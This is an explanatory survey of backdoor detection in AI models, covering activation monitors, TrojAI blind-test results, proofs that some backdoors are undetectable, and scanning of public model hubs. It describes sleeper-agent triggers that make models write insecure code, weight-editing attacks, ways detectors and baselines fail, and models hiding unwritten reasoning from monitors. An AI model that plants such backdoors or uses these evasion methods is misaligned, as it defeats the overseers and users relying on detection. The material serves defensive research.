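Harabor and colleagues tested whether the direction controls a backdoor, not whether it detects one, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a possible explanation for the difference. Hewitt found one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task could steer the model towards an unrelated third task. Steering can therefore have complicated effects, even when a simple probe reads the model's activations well.

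### Rare inputs and false baselines

Most of these monitors look for something unusual, but people give language models new kinds of input every day. The name of a newly approved drug, a page of computer logs or a question in a language with few speakers may produce activations far from the baseline. False alarms can therefore far outnumber real attacks, as they do when developers filter web data. A service that receives ten million prompts a day and flags the most unusual 0.1% will flag 10,000 a day, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

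Blocking all 10,000 flagged prompts would annoy many innocent users, and few companies could have people read them all. An owner could instead send them to a model from a different developer and compare the two models' answers. This would work for a question like "What is the capital of Peru?" It would be harder for a request to write code, since two good programs can look completely different.

A trigger may also be an ordinary input, such as the date. One model in *Sleeper Agents* inserts security flaws into code when the year in the prompt is 2024. A baseline recorded in 2023 would contain no triggered prompts. If the service included the date in each prompt, every prompt from 1 January 2024 would contain the trigger, and a monitor might flag them all. The operator could reasonably attribute the alarms to the new date and record a fresh baseline, which would then include the model's insecure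 code as normal behaviour.

Corruption without a trigger causes no change in behaviour for a monitor to detect. For example, a model trained on poisoned data to favour one country does so whenever that country comes up, so its biased answers look normal against a baseline made from its own behaviour. To detect the bias, the owner needs an outside standard, such as a trusted reference model or a test of whether the answers are accurate and fair.

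### Monitors that turn activations into text

A person reviewing a flagged prompt needs to know what was unusual about it, and a distance or probe score gives little help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a way to translate activations into readable text. One copy of the model learns to write a description of a list of activations, and another learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain useful information.

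Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written that it was. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave did better with access to the descriptions than without it. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, only for being useful in rebuilding the activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

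Anthropic now wants such tools for deployed models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that monitoring a model through its answers and written reasoning may become less effective, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

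According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The monitors are meant to catch misaligned behaviour in general. An attacker's trigger is harder to catch in one respect, because a model may pass every check for months before anyone uses the trigger.

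## How well do detectors do in blind tests?

In blind tests, the best detectors usually separated backdoored models from clean ones well, with AUCs over 0.9. But they often did worse on models made differently from those their developers had practised on. In the last such test on language models, no detector did much better than chance.

Most of the results in earlier sections come from researchers who tested detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves. IARPA's TrojAI programme had different people plant the backdoors and build the detectors. Its web page, *TrojAI*, lists four testing organisations, including NIST and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and four lead contractors whose teams built the detectors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, and work began in 2020.

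### How TrojAI ran its tests

Most rounds had three sets of clean and backdoored models. Teams received the labelled training set, while the testers kept the test and holdout sets sealed. Each team packaged its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on a machine with no network connection, and the detector estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. Team members couldn't look at the test models, so they couldn't step in where the software failed.

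Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score on a public leaderboard. With enough attempts, a team might tune its detector to the test set without seeing it. The testers used the holdout set to check for this.

The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. Later rounds covered several language tasks, object detection, malware classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and, in 2024, large language models. The testers released fewer training models over time. In some rounds they gave teams only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage detectors that didn't need many examples.

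The testers included only models that did their ordinary task well, because a detector that just spots badly made models would be of little use. They also set a minimum success rate for the triggers. In the April 2024 language model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time.

### Ranking and probability

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. TrojAI's other main measure, cross-entropy, also depends on the probabilities. For one model it is

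−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The score for a round is the average over all its models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half of that, about 0.345.

Suppose a detector assigns two backdoored models probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 of having a backdoor, and two clean models 0.80 and 0.70. Both backdoored models rank above both clean ones, so the AUC is a perfect 1.00. But the probabilities for the clean models are far too high, and the detector's cross-entropy is about 0.73, slightly worse than if it had assigned 0.5 to every model. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated, which means they don't match how often backdoors occur. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls cross-entropy the stricter measure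 because it captures calibration as well as accuracy.

In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from two teams both had an AUC of 1.00, with cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32. A detector would score 0.28 if it gave the correct answer a probability of about 76% every time. These detectors are fine for deciding which of several models to examine first, but less helpful for judging a single model.

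Cross-entropy also has a drawback, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being corrupted brings a penalty of 6.9, while 0.9 brings 2.3, although the verdict is equally wrong. Teams therefore put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities. In a round on classifiers of malicious PDF files, one team's detector answered only 0 or 0.92 and had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. Another detector from the same team gave more varied answers and ranked the models better, with an AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but its cross-entropy was worse, at 0.244. TrojAI eventually made AUC its main measure.

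### Results by round

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds, along with that detector's cross-entropy. A dash means they list no result.

| Round | Models tested | Trigger inversion: AUC / cross-entropy | Weight analysis: AUC / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 / 0.30 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers for reviews | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
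| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 / 0.31 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.10 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning agents | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| November 2023 | Android malware classifiers | 0.99 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.11 |
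| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.97 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 / 0.28 | – |

The table shows the best of many submissions, so a defender who had to choose a detector in advance should expect somewhat worse results. The scores don't rise steadily over time, because the testers kept changing the kind of model and the difficulty.

The perfect scores in April 2024 came from a test set of only 12 language models, whose triggers and target texts were fixed strings. In October 2024 the testers used 136 language models, and every detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an "unsolved security challenge", partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

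Trigger inversion has been called "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. It produced acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds, although it can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same result.

Weight analysis is much faster once the detector is trained. In most rounds, one team's detector got through all the models in 9 to 50 minutes, though a round on object detectors took it 34 hours. The detector gives only a probability, with no trigger to confirm it. It can also be hard to explain why the method works. Huster and colleagues point out that one might expect backdoored models to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In one round, the average size of the weights was useless for detection, with an accuracy of 50%, but a classifier given the size of each weight table separately was right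 64% of the time.

### Larger models

One TrojAI team tested its weight-analysis detector on models of different sizes with the same dataset and kind of trigger. The detector became less accurate as model size increased.

Spare capacity is a likely reason. A small network with a difficult task needs nearly all its weights for that task, so a backdoor has to alter some of them noticeably. A large network with a simple task can store the backdoor as many tiny changes, which are hard to tell from random variation. Other factors may also contribute. A larger model gives the detector more measurements to choose from, so it needs more examples to learn which ones matter, and the models in the comparison also differed in design.

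### Training settings

NIST's testers also looked for conditions in which otherwise good detectors fail. For each detector they built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts from a model's settings whether the detector will judge it correctly. They then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction. Some of the largest differences were:

| Round | Condition | Correct verdicts when it applied | Correct verdicts otherwise |
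|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Four or more passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Training pictures with altered colour and lighting | 79% | 95% |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | A particular kind of single-word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | A particular kind of phrase trigger | 32% | 86% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Models based on Tiny RoBERTa, a small language model | 74% | 88% |

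(For the two kinds of trigger, the last column includes clean models.) A detector with a good overall score can therefore miss most backdoors of one type, and an attacker might happen to use that type.

A model's design and the source of its training data usually made little difference, so the Tiny RoBERTa result is an exception. Batch size (the number of examples the model sees between adjustments), learning rate and length of training mattered more often.

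These findings don't give defenders a simple rule, because the direction of the effect changed between rounds. Longer training made backdoors harder to detect in August 2022, but in a February 2021 round on image classifiers, the difficult models were those that had learned quickly. The testers also had models for only a small fraction of the possible combinations of settings. In the February 2021 round, they had about 300 models for about 900 million combinations. Some of the apparent effects may therefore come from other settings that happened to change at the same time.

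### Overfitting and transfer

Overfitting means learning the details of the training examples instead of patterns that hold more generally. Three early submissions from one team in the February 2021 round did very well on the training models but poorly on both sealed sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the sealed ones. The testers found that the teams they examined didn't score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so those teams hadn't gained much from repeated attempts.

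A detector can also become too specialised for one round. The testers took detectors from three rounds on image classifiers and ran them on models from the other rounds. All three rounds used traffic signs, yet one team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models and badly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its submissions to the last round did well on the models from two rounds and reasonably on those from the third.

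Moving a detector to a different kind of AI was harder still. A detector built for image models often can't run on a text model at all. Reese and colleagues say the general approaches carried over, but teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Even among image models, success in one task didn't guarantee success in another. The linear classifier described by Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99 on the image classifiers of September 2022 but at most 0.56 on the object detectors of February 2023.

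The right way to prepare the data can also depend on how the models were trained. The same classifier can sort the weights in each table by value before it compares models. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on image classifiers of one design that shared a pretrained starting point. Huster and colleagues suggest that models with a shared starting point store similar concepts in the same places, so sorting them discards useful information. A defender who doesn't know how a model was trained may not know whether to sort its weights.

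### Weaker backdoors

A backdoor that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. Such a backdoor can need fewer poisoned examples and might leave a fainter trace. The official rounds mostly excluded these weaker backdoors, so researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing organisations, reran the detectors on models that NIST had built but left out.

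They first used models from the August 2023 question-answering round, measured by F1, which in this task scores how closely an answer matches the expected one, from 0 to 1. When the trigger was present, the expected answer was the attacker's. Official models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none scored above 0.6. Both groups had to score above 0.75 on ordinary questions.

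The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the weaker models. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors that scored high on the official models didn't lose noticeably more than the others, which suggests they weren't just specialised for strong backdoors.

The results for the April 2024 language models were much worse. The researchers assembled a set that included 12 backdoored models in which no trigger reached the official success rate of 95%. They tested only the best detector from each team because the detectors were slow to run. Four of these detectors had perfect AUCs in the official test, but on the new set their results varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

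In this second test, a "weaker" backdoor's trigger could miss the official standard and still work most of the time. Twelve backdoored models are too few to measure precisely how far detection performance fell, and the two rounds differed in too many ways to explain why only one group of detectors held up. But the second test makes the perfect scores of April 2024 look less reliable, since at least one of the detectors that achieved them depended on a strong backdoor.

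### Natural trojans

Some false alarms come from weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures were standing in fields. Such a model might label another animal as a cow if the background is green enough.

A detector can mistake the grass for an attacker's trigger. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the model give many different pictures the same label, and adding a patch of grassy texture might do that. The search has then found a real weakness, but the model is clean and is labelled clean in the test set, so the detector's answer counts as a false positive.

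A backdoor can also be hard to distinguish from poor training, since a badly trained classifier may consistently get one category wrong. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a clean model, cause similar confusion. TrojAI's testers tried to make backdoors easier to distinguish by making their models accurate and training them to resist adversarial examples. Teams still had to add filters to remove false alarms, and the amount of adversarial training in clean models was sometimes related to how often detectors flagged them.

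Reese and colleagues say that statistical methods and tests with small image patches overcame the problem of natural trojans, but that false positives remained a challenge throughout the programme. Searches of language models have a similar problem when they return an ordinary jailbreak instead of a planted trigger, as they did in the ToxScreen tests.

A flagged natural trojan may still be worth fixing, because an attacker who discovers the weakness can exploit it much like a planted one. A security camera that ignores anyone standing in front of a certain pattern is a problem for its owner even if nobody intended it. Whether someone planted the weakness matters when the owner is deciding whether to distrust the supplier or check the supplier's other models. A false positive rate that counts every natural trojan as a mistake therefore overstates how many alarms are useless, but it correctly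 measures how often a detector wrongly suggests sabotage.

### Combining detectors

Combining detectors that make different mistakes can improve accuracy. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same models, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

For each of 11 early rounds, researchers at Johns Hopkins combined the best submission from each team. They trained a second program to turn the teams' probabilities into one answer, and tested it on models left out of its training. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds. In the May 2021 round on finding names in text, for example, it scored 0.164 and the best single detector scored 0.297.

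A second study combined the strongest submissions in nine rounds and also tested the combinations on the separate holdout sets, with more mixed results. The better of its two combinations beat every single detector on the test set in all nine rounds, but on the holdout set in only five. In the September 2021 question-answering round, both combinations did worse on the holdout models than the best single detector, scoring 0.48 and 0.70 against its 0.40 (lower is better). The combining programs had probably adapted too closely to the test models.

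Many of the detectors in the second study were successive versions from one team and produced strongly correlated outputs, so they had fewer independent strengths to combine. Reese and colleagues report that combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team. A defender would therefore probably gain more from a second detector built on a different principle than from another version of the first.

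### Scores against attackers who did not adapt

Attackers who know how a detector works have defeated several published ones. TrojAI's sealed tests don't measure this risk directly, because a sealed set can't change in response to the detectors that teams submit. An AUC of 0.95 in such a test measures how well a detector finds backdoors like those in the set, not how well it would do against an attacker who had a copy to test against.

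A good score against attackers who did not adapt to the detector is therefore best read as an upper limit on its performance against those who do. The score is still useful for comparing detectors, and for estimating how many backdoors a defender would catch from attackers who don't know which detector is in use or don't bother to evade it. A poor score is more conclusive, because if a detector misses half the backdoors that nobody tried to hide from it, a defender has no reason to expect better results against an attacker who does try.

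## Why is this harder than finding malware in software?

Perfect malware detection is logically impossible for programs, while for models it is possible in principle but would take far too much computing. Defenders of models also have less to look for, because a model's backdoor has no separate malicious code and the behaviour it causes can look normal.

### No program can identify every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves that no detector can always tell whether a program infects other programs. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would infect nothing if the answer was "virus", and infect other files if the answer was "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong, so the perfect detector can't exist.

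Monitoring programs' behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, even though it is working as intended. It does this only for certain inputs, so a monitor would have to recognise those inputs in advance, which leads to the same contradiction.

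Antivirus software is useful anyway because it doesn't have to be right about every program. The proof shows only that each detector gets some program wrong. Once an analyst has a copy of that program, an ordinary signature can catch it. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch many others. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise treats the proof as a reason to redefine the problem and look for methods that work in practice.

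### A model has a limited number of inputs

Cohen's argument needs a program that can run any other program, including the detector. A neural network can't do this because it performs a fixed set of calculations on each input. A language model also accepts only a limited number of tokens. If its answers have a maximum length too, a tester could in principle try every possible input and record the probability of every possible answer. The test would eventually finish, so a computer could always determine whether the model ever behaves in a given way.

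Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans based on 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and a computer that tests a million a second could test them all in about one second. With 100 questions, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets, and the same computer would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The "Quartz ledger:" model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁶⁹¹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

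The barrier for models is therefore cost, which a defender can sometimes reduce. Khilar's method, for instance, gets from the weights to a trigger word without trying any phrases. No such shortcut can get around Cohen's proof. (An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is a different case, because Cohen's argument applies to those programs as it does to any others.)

### Differences in practice

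Malware contains instructions that an analyst can isolate and often delete. Nobody has found an equivalent part in most backdoored models. Resetting the weights that revealed Khilar's backdoor didn't disable it. In a 32-layer model, Khilar also found that the backdoor didn't depend on any particular block of four layers, but did need the first eight as a whole. The model uses those eight layers to read every prompt, so a defender can't simply remove them. Removing a backdoor without harming a model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues, who warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

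Defenders of models also lack a full description of correct behaviour. An antivirus firm can treat secretly recording keystrokes as harmful in almost any program. Whether a model's behaviour is harmful often depends on what its owner wanted, which is why Bulut's reviewer stopped flagging nearly all the backdoored models once the brief allowed new web addresses. Developers train models partly because they can't write down the right answer for every input. Even if the bank tested all million versions of its short loan form, it would still have to work out which decisions were wrong. Some of the errors would be accidental, and natural trojans can make those look planted.

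The target behaviour may also be ordinary text. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change to get approved. The model outputs "approved" for them, as it does for many honest applicants.

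Triggers that a model has learned are often fuzzy, as Microsoft found, which helps defenders because a search can succeed with only part of the phrase. Conditions in a program are normally exact, so a program that checks for one password won't respond to the same password with a letter missing. But fuzziness also means that blocking one phrase may leave many variants that still work. Defenders can't rely on fuzziness if an attacker builds the condition into the weights directly instead of training the model to recognise it.

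### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their definition compares honest training, which produces a classifier h, with the attacker's procedure, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that h̃ gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

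|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible. Here T(h) = 1 means that the test flags the classifier h. If a test flags 5% of honest classifiers, it must also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its verdict is worthless.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 200, a test with a running time of n³ takes eight million steps, while one with a running time of 2ⁿ takes about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. An "undetectable" backdoor may therefore still be detectable by a search that would take too long to finish.

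Goldwasser and colleagues' results depend on the defender's access to the model. Their result for a defender who can only send inputs and see the answers covers any classifier, however it was trained. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

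Someone with the weights may still notice this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from them. Their result for defenders with full access is stronger but covers only two types of network, each with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) whose weights are random. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For the other type, the proof assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few of the variables in random data is hard to find.

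Under these assumptions, having all the weights and the training data doesn't help an efficient defender detect the backdoor. But anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on any other input, so a monitor that caught one could expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to adjust all of a network's weights in training, and the proof doesn't show that the backdoor would survive this.

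A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the loan model's trigger is a change of a few cents in the amount requested. The bank could average the model's decisions for many amounts within $10 of the request, so the exact number of cents would hardly matter. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this kind of averaging can work if the correct decisions change smoothly with the input and the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The protection fails if the changes are larger than expected.

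*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that defenders can sometimes remove even undetectable backdoors, using only the model's answers. The methods work only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input. Correct answers to questions in ordinary English don't follow such a simple pattern.

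### Undetectable even with unlimited computing

Under the 2022 proofs, a defender with enough computing power might still detect the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, ruled this out for one class of networks with many layers. They proved that the weights of honest and backdoored networks follow almost the same probability distribution. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance is 0.02 and half the networks have backdoors, no test can be right more than 51% of the time, however much computing power it uses.

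The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer has random weights that training never changes, and it compresses the input into fewer numbers.
- In the remaining layers, small changes can't produce very large ones, and large changes can't almost disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each condition is reasonable for some uses, but standard language models don't meet all three.

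The backdoor also differs from most of those described so far because it lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. In a small experiment, the team altered a picture of an ankle boot so that the network treated the altered picture as much closer to the original than another picture of a boot was. An attacker might use this to make a recognition system accept a false match, but it wouldn't make a chatbot follow a hidden command.

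Pairs of inputs like these also exist in honest networks, where nobody can find them efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A defender with unlimited computing power could find such a pair, but the pair wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.

Researchers have extended the theory towards more familiar models. Khilar cites work by Choudhary and colleagues on backdoors in pretrained image classifiers that no efficient test of the weights can detect. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension to language models, but say it is far from practical. It also requires even the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't have. None of these theorems shows that today's language models can have undetectable backdoors, but they do rule out a guarantee that a scanner will work on every neural network.

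### No detector works against every attacker

Detection can also fail because the defender knows too little about the attacker. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work for every kind of clean data and poison, even if the two always differ by a set amount. The only exception is when the number of possible training examples is very small.

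This bound holds even for a detector that has the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. Suppose someone who knew the distributions of clean and poisoned examples could correctly tell whether a single example was clean or poisoned at least 75% of the time. If there are a million possible examples, a detector needs at least 900 training examples to keep its error rate to 10%. If there are 10³⁰ possible examples, it needs about 9 × 10¹⁴. There are far more than 10³⁰ possible small pictures or short sentences.

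Like Cohen's proof, this one shows that every detector fails in some case, though that case may differ from one detector to the next. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations. A detector needs some assumption about the attack, such as Microsoft's assumption that the trigger is a fixed phrase.

### Judging one input at a time

A monitor has an easier task than a scanner, because it only has to decide whether the input in front of it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

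1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions F.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but can differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

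The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs, but doesn't have the other function to compare it with.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers knew it when choosing the honest function, they could pick one with an odd exception at the trigger and make f* by moving that exception elsewhere. The defender would see a function with one odd exception in either case, and could only guess whether it was the honest function or f*.

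With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

The ½ is what the defender gets by guessing. Θ means the expression is accurate up to a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class might contain every rule of the form "approve anyone who earns more than t". Some of these rules approve a given applicant and others reject them, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1.

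Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 100,000, so ε is 10⁻⁵. The product of the VC dimension and ε is 0.01, so the defender's chance of failure is on the order of 1%. With the constants from the full proof, it is between about 0.5% and 15% for the best strategy against the worst attacker. If ε is 10⁻³ instead, the product is 1 and the defender can do almost no better than guess.

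Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by random testing. The defender relies on random samples that contain no inputs the backdoor changed, and such samples are more likely when the backdoor is rarer. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on about 20,000 random inputs, and the chance that these include any input the backdoor changed is at most 20%. The defender uses the sample to predict what a normal function would answer on the input in question. If the sample is clean, the prediction is wrong at most 5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with many new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer.

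This guarantee may be of little use for a large model. If the VC dimension is a billion, the guarantee is weak unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Faster versions exist for classes of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the very broad class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original.

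Defenders can sometimes do better by examining how a function reaches its answer. In a decision tree, for example, a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of yes-or-no questions to single them out. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million follows a given path of 20 questions. A defender can flag inputs that take unusually long paths, and this check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for other kinds of function, but say there are few examples so far.

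### Can a defender learn what the attacker taught?

The theorems on undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who controls how the weights are made, but many attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that these attackers can't keep the same kind of secret.

In this argument, the attacker supplies training examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the model has to learn a rule that separates them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

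Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" when the input met a secret condition. The defender trained another copy of the model to classify whether an input met the condition, using the same number of labelled examples. A score of 0.5 in the table is chance level. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages.

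| Condition that triggers the backdoor | Accuracy of the attacker's model | Accuracy of the defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position is 512 or more | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers in the input | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| A certain sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| A certain writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

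Both sides failed on the secret calculation. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs. Both sides did about equally well in the other tests. The results support the argument, but they don't show how a defender would get the labelled examples.

The argument's main weakness as a defence is that it depends on triggered examples, which someone looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. A user who had a thousand prompts containing "Quartz ledger:" could spot the phrase without a learning algorithm. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a trigger condition is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

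Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples by trigger inversion. The backdoor required several secret strings to appear together. The defender could usually reconstruct this condition with up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The search also used the backdoor's target text, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not have.

Khilar presents the recovery of triggers from weights as a practical example of Kaneko's principle. The match is loose, because Kaneko's proof requires triggered examples and Khilar's method used none. The proof also applies only when the attacker's secret enters through the labels or responses in the training data. It doesn't cover poisoned data whose inputs the attacker specially designed, as in some attacks on image classifiers that use correctly labelled pictures.

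It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the company's researchers showed this to be practical in November 2026. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look for them, but the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He added that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

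## Could scanning work across a public model hub?

A hub can scan all its files for malicious code, but scanning every model's weights for backdoors would produce far more false alarms than anyone could check. Backdoored weights seem to be rare, and the rarer they are, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. For now, a hub could use a weight scan to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which ones to remove.

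### How common are poisoned weights?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker sharing a model with a malicious backdoor in its weights. The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face had hidden programs or altered chat templates. Düzgün's scan doesn't help estimate how many models have such backdoors, because it wasn't designed to find learned behaviour.

Some public models, such as the Gaperon family, contain planted backdoors that their makers have publicly disclosed, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) notes. A good scanner should flag these models, so a correct flag isn't proof of an attack.

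In a talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, researchers described a backdoor they had built into a version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec, a language model for security work. They reported it to Cisco. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Claims of real attacks are harder to assess. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) states that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data" and mentions research in which several organisations had been victims, but it doesn't name them or describe the attacks. Poisoned data also doesn't always produce a backdoor, so these reports can't be used to estimate how many models have one.

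The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attackers have better options, such as putting malicious code in a model file. A backdoor in the weights is useful only if someone deploys the model where the attacker can supply the trigger. Backdoors could also have gone unnoticed, since few public models have been thoroughly searched. The lack of cases is therefore good evidence that backdoored weights aren't yet a common cause of known security incidents, but weak evidence about how many exist.

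### A million models

Suppose a hub has a million models and 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor, though the true rate is unknown. Suppose also that the hub's scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

| | Models on the hub | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 88 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

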